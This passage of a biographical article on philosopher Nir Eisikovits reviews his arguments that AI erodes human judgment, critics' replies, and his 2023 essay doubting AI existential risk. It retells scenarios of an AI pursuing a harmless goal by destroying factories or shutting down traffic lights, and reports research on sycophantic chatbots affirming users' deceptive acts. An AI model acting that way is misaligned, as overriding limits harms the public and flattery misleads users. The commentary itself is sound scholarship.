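Eisikovits and Feldman illustrate the loss with a case from *Practical Wisdom* (2011) by Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe, involving Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man called Michael had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum sentence was two years. Forer decided that the crime was out of character and gave him 11 months, letting him leave jail during the day to work. He served the sentence, found a new job and got his life back in order. But the prosecution had appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

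Eisikovits and Feldman admit that sentencing rules are not machine learning, but they consider the two close enough because both replace a person's judgment with a procedure. They say Forer left because she was no longer allowed to judge. They call her work "demoralized", meaning both that she lost heart and that the work lost its moral content.

The case is moving, but it supports a different conclusion from the main one. Forer kept her ability to judge and resigned because the law would not let her use it, so her story shows that judging can make work meaningful, not that people forget how to do it. Much of its force also comes from the bad result, a second punishment for a man who had already recovered, while Eisikovits and Feldman are supposed to be discussing algorithms that decide at least as well as people. A fairer test would be a judge who resigned because a machine kept giving better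 sentences than hers, and many readers would feel less sympathy for that judge.

### Fairer outcomes and more leisure

Eisikovits and Feldman raise this objection themselves and call it important and powerful. Human judgment has treated many people badly. A critic may say that if algorithms would treat them better, the virtuous thing is to hand the decisions over, and that protecting the process of judging at those people's expense seems self-indulgent. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that people value being able to judge as well as good outcomes, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer results are worth the loss of a basic capacity. They repeat that the loss may spread to parts of life where no algorithm is available.

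This reply treats the choice as if one person both gained and lost, but usually the loan officer loses practice at judging and the applicant gets a fairer decision. An applicant whom a biased officer would have turned down has little reason to accept the refusal so that the officer can develop his character. The appeal to a wider decline is a better answer, because a society of poor judges would eventually harm the applicant too, but it depends on the step for which they have no evidence.

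Eisikovits and Feldman also answer a more optimistic critic, who sees no loss because automation will free people for more creative work, or for hobbies, art and family life, where they can practice judgment. They reply that not everybody can become a strategist and that companies buy AI to employ fewer people. Leisure would help, they say, only if governments made a life with less work affordable and people used their free time actively instead of letting machines look after them. They argue that these benefits are hypothetical, while the losses are happening now.

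They are right to ask who will pay for this leisure, but they underrate how much judgment ordinary life already demands. Raising a child or caring for a sick parent requires people to weigh particulars more than most office jobs do, and nobody needs a new economic policy to start doing either. The argument is stronger if AI enters private life as well, and since they wrote, people have begun asking chatbots for advice about their friendships and children.

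### Listening without obeying

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, two philosophers in Taipei, published a reply in 2024. They find the worry convincing but think Eisikovits and Feldman restate their position instead of answering the critic. To make the problem as hard as possible, they imagine a superintelligence that shares human values and poses no danger. Two principles then conflict. People should use their own reason as much as they can, because a good life requires it, but they should also defer to the machine, because it is more likely to be right. Tsai and Ku take the second principle from Bostrom.

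Tsai and Ku propose that people should "heed" the machine without deferring to it. A person would first reach her own judgment, then look at the machine's answer and the reasons for it, and study any difference between the two. She would give the machine's answer great weight where the machine is clearly superior, but she would still decide. Tsai and Ku answer the complaint that this wastes effort when the machine is right anyway by pointing out that people still walk and run for exercise, although cars are faster.

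This is sensible advice for an individual. It is less useful to an employee whose company bought the system to save her time, since she would have to do the whole job before consulting it. Tsai and Ku also cite research in which people trusted AI advice even when it was wrong. If the system is nearly always right, people who see this will nearly always adopt its answer, and they may find it hard to keep making a serious attempt of their own first.

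Yang (2026) tries to supply the missing motive in *Against Moral Deference*, which he wrote as a fourth-year undergraduate at Vanderbilt University and published in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal. He argues that even machines that could choose their own ethical standards and act on them could not be responsible for what they did. Aristotle held that to be responsible for an action, a person must control it and know what she is doing. Yang thinks an advanced machine could control its actions. But he holds that knowing what one is doing includes seeing what matters morally, which takes feelings such as fear, pity and shame, and that a machine without consciousness has none. He adds that punishing such a machine would mean nothing to a victim, and compares it to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill and hurt someone.

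Yang expects people to keep thinking because they must take the blame, which the machine cannot do. He goes further than Tsai and Ku by arguing that such machines could improve human judgment. A hospital committee that allocates organs could leave the medical data and survival estimates to the machine and spend its time deciding how to weigh quality of life against length of life. If the machine's answer differed from the committee's, the members would have to work out which was right, and they would learn from it either way.

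Yang also gives a practical reason to keep people in charge. A machine that is right 95% of the time will get five judgments in a row right only about 77% of the time, and ten in a row less than 60%. This assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. The same arithmetic applies to human judges, so it supports keeping people in charge only where they are more accurate or can catch the machine's mistakes.

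He takes seriously the objection that routine tasks may be where people acquire the skill for harder ones. He answers that schools and regulators should stop children from relying on machines too much, while adults who already have good judgment can be trusted to stay engaged because they remain responsible. This leaves out young adults in their first jobs, who are responsible for their work but still learning it. Philosophers also cannot settle by argument whether responsibility keeps experienced people attentive, because that is a question about how people behave.

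### Colonoscopies in Poland

Some evidence comes from a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for detecting adenomas at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the system's help, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

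Before the doctors began using the system, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This is a large drop in a short time, and it was measured in real patients rather than in a laboratory task. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without access to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centers' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Because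 randomized trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, this suggests that the workload or the mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

The study also fits the theory of lost practice imperfectly. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and because they were doing more in total, the number done without it had not fallen much. If their skill did decline, they may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, which would be more a change in attention than a lack of practice. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a much narrower ability than phronesis. Eisikovits and Feldman would need evidence that people who stop making decisions about loans or criminal sentences become worse at judging other people, which a study of colonoscopies cannot provide.

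The result is harder to reconcile with Yang's argument. The Polish doctors remained fully responsible for their patients, and a missed adenoma can be fatal, so they had the incentive that he expects to keep people engaged. If AI caused even part of the decline, that incentive was not enough.

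## Public commentary on AI and present role (2023 to 2026)

"AI and Phronesis" came out shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following summer, many people were asking whether AI might kill everyone. Eisikovits responded with an essay for The Conversation, "AI is an existential threat – just not the way you think". Fortune reprinted it on July 7, 2023, as "The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb", and Scientific American as "AI Is an Existential Threat".

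### The essay of July 2023

He was responding to a one-sentence statement released that May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organization. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories declared that the world should make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they named pandemics and nuclear war as examples. People in this debate use the term "existential risk" mainly for extinction, but it also covers comparable permanent catastrophes.

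Eisikovits retells a thought experiment of Bostrom's to explain how AI might cause such a disaster while pursuing a harmless goal. Someone tells an AI system to make as many paper clips as possible, and it destroys factories and causes car accidents to get raw materials. In a milder version, someone asks for a table at a popular restaurant, and the system shuts down cellular networks and traffic lights so that other diners can't get there first.

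Eisikovits considers these fears "overblown and misdirected." He acknowledges that AI does harm. He notes that Russian operatives probably used an avatar of Petro Poroshenko, the former Ukrainian president, to try to embarrass the Kremlin critic Bill Browder. Criminals clone voices, and software for lending and hiring can repeat old prejudices. He thinks policymakers should deal with these harms but calls them "hardly cataclysmic."

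He then compares AI with the two dangers in the statement. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and caused a mental health crisis and serious economic trouble. The atomic bombs dropped on Japan probably killed more than 200,000, and in 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to annihilation. He writes that AI is "simply nowhere near" being able to do such damage.

This comparison sets what pandemics and nuclear weapons have already done against what AI could do in 2023, but the signatories were warning about the future. The same reasoning would have counted against a physicist who warned of nuclear weapons in 1940, before anyone had built one. The death tolls therefore add little to the argument, which depends on how capable Eisikovits thinks AI is and will become.

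Eisikovits believes AI poses an existential danger in the philosophical sense of changing what it is like to be human. He predicts three losses. The first is the capacity for practical judgment, the subject of his work with Feldman. The second is chance encounters, because people value places and people they come across by accident, and recommendation algorithms replace those accidents with prediction. The third is critical thinking, which teachers develop through writing assignments that ChatGPT was making pointless. He concludes that humanity will survive, but in an impoverished state, and ends with T. S. Eliot's line about a world that ends "not with a bang but a whimper."

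### Planning and access in 2026

Eisikovits argued that AI could not cause a catastrophe because it performed specific tasks and was far from being able to choose goals and work out the subordinate goals needed to reach them. He added that it lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

The first reason no longer holds. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent must divide the job into parts, decide what to do first and change the plan when something fails. The restaurant story requires the same kind of planning, although most agents use it for harmless work such as fixing code.

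The second reason, AI's limited access, reflects how people had set AI up in 2023 more than what the technology could do. Access depends on which systems people connect agents to and whether agents can get into others, and both can change quickly. Eisikovits can fairly say that AI has caused nothing on the scale of a pandemic, but its access may not stay limited.

In an interview for CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of everyday artificial intelligence*, Eisikovits said it was a misconception that we are approaching "a sentient kind of Skynet AI" that forms its own intentions, and that this was not likely soon. Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. But the scenarios do not require sentience or intentions of the machine's own. In Bostrom's, a person gives the paper clip machine its goal. Someone could agree with everything Eisikovits says about machine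 consciousness and still worry about what a competent, unconscious system might do.

Eisikovits does not appear to have revised his view of catastrophic risk in print. He comes closest in an early 2026 essay about universities, *The greatest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating*, which he wrote with Jake Burley, a junior research fellow at the Applied Ethics Center. They call truly autonomous technology "aspirational" but say that an AI system able to conduct studies on its own is "becoming increasingly realistic." This is a significant concession, because conducting a study requires the layered planning that Eisikovits thought was far off in 2023. He and Burley discuss only what such a system would mean for universities.

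He has also debated the subject with Hughes on their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, including in an episode on existential risk recorded in Cambridge. According to My Podcast Data, an October 2024 episode on artificial general intelligence covered whether AI might evolve beyond human control. In March 2025 they discussed *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on how well things could go with AI. He may have qualified his position in these conversations.

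### Can both dangers be real?

Progress in AI undermines Eisikovits's argument about catastrophe, but if anything it strengthens his claim that people lose abilities by relying on AI, because people hand over more decisions to a system that makes them well.

Those who take existential risk seriously can therefore accept Eisikovits's account of what people are losing and ask why it should count against their own concern. The signatories of the 2023 statement used the word "alongside" and did not ask anyone to ignore other problems. In a 2026 collection of essays on human resilience in the age of AI, Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, evidently saw no need to choose between the two subjects when he responded to a question about the emotional and ethical capacities people should cultivate. He warns in his essay that the algorithms meant to keep AI systems aligned with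 the people they serve do not always work.

The dangers may also make each other worse. People have to decide whether a powerful system is safe to release, whether its explanation of a strange action is believable and when to shut it down. These decisions require practical wisdom because they depend on particulars that rules don't fully cover. If Eisikovits is right that people are losing this wisdom, they will be worse at preventing the catastrophes he doubts will happen.

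His remaining answer is that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from quieter losses. That is possible, since newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, but he offers no evidence for it. His own description of the stakes also makes it hard to put the quieter losses first, because he says humanity will survive them. Even a modest chance of extinction would therefore deserve a great deal of attention. His ranking is justified only if that chance is negligible, and he argued for that mainly from the limits of AI in 2023.

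### Writing, learning and flattery

His prediction about writing has partly come true. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who examined the dissertations of nearly everyone who earned a science or engineering doctorate in the United States from 2019 to 2026. They analyzed every abstract and checked the results against a sample of complete dissertations. They found no AI writing before 2023 but found it in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026, and the share was growing rapidly.

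ChatGPT has not eliminated the dissertation, but some students now do less of the writing themselves. The finding is only indirect evidence about critical thinking. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds, some of whom may have worked out the ideas themselves and used a chatbot to improve the English. Doctoral students in science also do much of their thinking in the laboratory before they write anything.

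In their essay on universities, Eisikovits and Burley say cognitive psychology has shown that students develop by writing drafts, failing, and revising weak arguments.

This supports the view that people learn by making the effort themselves, but it does not establish the broader prediction that AI will make students lose their ability to think critically. Much depends on whether students use chatbots to avoid the effort or to get explanations and more practice, and counting dissertations containing AI writing does not show which they did.

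The best evidence that AI can affect moral judgment comes from research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

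Owning up to a mistake takes good judgment, so this is much closer to phronesis than spotting growths in a colonoscopy is. But Cheng and colleagues measured an effect right after an exchange, while Eisikovits predicts a lasting decline. The cause is also different, because he and Feldman worried that machines that decide well would leave people without practice, whereas a flattering chatbot gives bad advice. Eisikovits and Cody Turner have since examined the moral and intellectual harms of sycophancy in "Programmed to Please" (2026).

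### What universities are for

In their 2026 essay, Eisikovits and Burley argue that the debate about cheating misses most of what AI is changing in higher education. Universities already use software to review applications and flag students who might fail. This raises questions about privacy and bias, but universities have compliance offices and review boards that deal with them, if imperfectly. Chatbots that tutor students or draft lectures create newer difficulties. A student may not know whether a teacher or a machine wrote the comments on her paper. If the teacher used AI to write the assignment and the student used it to write the answer, it is hard to say who is evaluating what.

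Eisikovits and Burley worry most about AI agents that take over whole parts of teaching and research. Graduate students learn to teach and do research by doing routine work for more experienced people. If agents do this work instead, a university could go on producing courses and publications while fewer people become experts. Eisikovits and Burley think this matters because a university should form people who can judge for themselves, as well as produce degrees and discoveries. If its purpose were only to produce degrees and discoveries, it would have good reason to use whatever produces them most cheaply.

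This argument is stronger than the one in "AI and Phronesis", which requires readers to believe that a manager who stops making judgments at work will judge badly at home. Here they need to accept only that beginners learn a job by doing its easier parts, which is hard to dispute. The argument also covers the young adults whom Yang's defense of AI advice left out.

It is less clear what a university should do about it. A professor can give students work that a machine could do, just as she can assign essays purely as practice. But a laboratory that trains students slowly may publish less than a rival that relies on AI agents, and then lose grants to it. Eisikovits and Burley say that universities must ask what they owe their students, but don't explain how one university could act on the answer without losing funding to others that don't.

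### Wishes without friction

With Alec Stubbs, Eisikovits has begun a project on AI as a "wish-fulfillment machine", a technology meant to remove friction from people's lives. In their 2025 conversation, they give the examples of chatbot friends, "grief-bots" that imitate dead relatives, and generative AI that takes the drudgery out of creative work. A human friend can be busy or disagree, and a musician may practice for years before playing well. Eisikovits and Stubbs will have to distinguish this kind of friction from useless friction, such as having to fill in the same form twice.

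Eisikovits told CommonWealth Beacon that we admire a great performance because we are awed by the performer's gift. When technology generates the performance, he said, we admire an engineer instead, and he is not sure what art can still do for us. This explains why people are disappointed to learn that a machine produced a virtuoso recording, but it applies less well to a song that people love without knowing or caring who wrote it.

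In a June 2025 essay, which Religion Unplugged republished as *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, Eisikovits and Feldman object to using AI to recreate the dead for public purposes. They set aside grief-bots, which are meant to comfort relatives. One of their cases is Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver shot dead in 2021. At his killer's sentencing in 2025, an AI video of Pelkey delivered a statement his family had written. The judge said he was deeply moved and imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Another case is the BBC's use of a likeness of Agatha Christie to teach a writing course.

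Eisikovits and Feldman ask whether the dead would have agreed to these videos, and they doubt that an estate's permission settles the matter. They also think a dead person's reputation depends partly on absence. Pericles told the Athenians that even extremely virtuous people would hardly be esteemed as highly in life as the dead are, and a dead statesman who keeps reappearing to comment on the news may lose this advantage. Finally, they object that the videos manipulate audiences, even when the cause is good. An imitation of Martin Luther King Jr. could urge Americans to be moderate, but nobody knows what King would have thought of their present divisions.

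The Pelkey case best supports Eisikovits and Feldman's concern about manipulation, because a prison sentence should not depend on how lifelike a video is. It is less clear that the video caused this sentence, since a judge may impose the maximum without one. Their further claim, that such imitations disrespect our own capacity to imagine, is hard to limit to AI. Actors have played dead kings for centuries, and audiences seem to imagine no less as a result. Eisikovits and Feldman could reply that realistic video may lead viewers to forget that somebody else wrote the words.

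The Center's policy papers apply similar concerns to particular industries. *The Ethics of Automating Therapy* (2024), by Burley, Hughes, Stubbs and Eisikovits, starts with the mental health crisis and widespread loneliness, which have made chatbots attractive as a cheap remedy. Eisikovits also gave a radio interview titled "Why a Chatbot Therapist Could Be Worse than No Therapist at All". Whether it is worse depends on the patient, since someone in danger needs a person who can intervene, while someone with milder troubles may otherwise wait months for treatment. He also helped write other policy papers, including one on the metaverse, the immersive online world that technology companies were promoting, and one on autonomous weapons and the war in Ukraine.

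### Replacement at work and the basis of rights

Two academic papers from 2022 apply ideas from his political philosophy to AI. Burley began "Workplace Automation and Political Replacement: A Valid Analogy?" with an undergraduate grant from the Center, according to Brandeis University's *MA student, Jake Burley, collaborates on Policy Paper*. He and Eisikovits examine whether losing one's work to a machine resembles the feeling of being replaced by another group, a feeling central to Eisikovits's account of humiliation.

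The comparison has some merit, because a laid-off worker may lose her standing in a town or a family as well as her wages, and money alone would not restore it. But many people who fear political replacement believe in a plot that does not exist, while the worker may be right about what happened to her. She also has no rival group to resent, because a machine replaced her. Her anger may turn towards her employer or, more dangerously, towards people who had nothing to do with it.

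Eisikovits wrote the other paper, "AI and the Grounds for Human Rights", for a symposium on a book by his former co-editor Claudio Corradetti. He worries that capable machines could weaken the usual justification for human rights, which is based on people's ability to reason and make decisions. How serious this worry is depends on how strong that justification is. Infants have rights though they cannot yet reason or make decisions, so many philosophers base rights at least partly on people's needs and capacity to suffer, which machines would not reduce by reasoning better than people.

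### Present role

At the end of 2026, Eisikovits is still a professor of philosophy at UMass Boston and director of the Applied Ethics Center. The Center works with the City of Boston on Tech Talk, a program in which faculty and youth leaders discuss how social media and AI affect teenagers. Joseph Chapa has written much of the Center's recent public work on AI and war. He testified before a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives in September 2026.

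Eisikovits and Hughes release an episode of their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, every other week, and had reached 50 episodes by September 2026. The podcast's description calls Hughes the optimist and Eisikovits the "Luddite", a stronger word than the "techno skeptic" he uses for himself. Both also took part in the University of New Hampshire's Sidore lecture series in spring 2026. The university's *Sidore Spring 2026 Moderator and Presenter Bios* lists the militarization of AI and the risks of autonomous systems among Eisikovits's subjects and describes him as an adviser to organizations that work on resolving conflicts.

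On October 27, 2026, UMass Boston held a one-day conference, *Ethics & The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which advises the Vatican, and a Latin American network on AI and human development. The agenda lists Eisikovits first for welcoming remarks, ahead of the president of the University of Massachusetts, a former Argentine justice minister, and the chancellor of UMass Boston.
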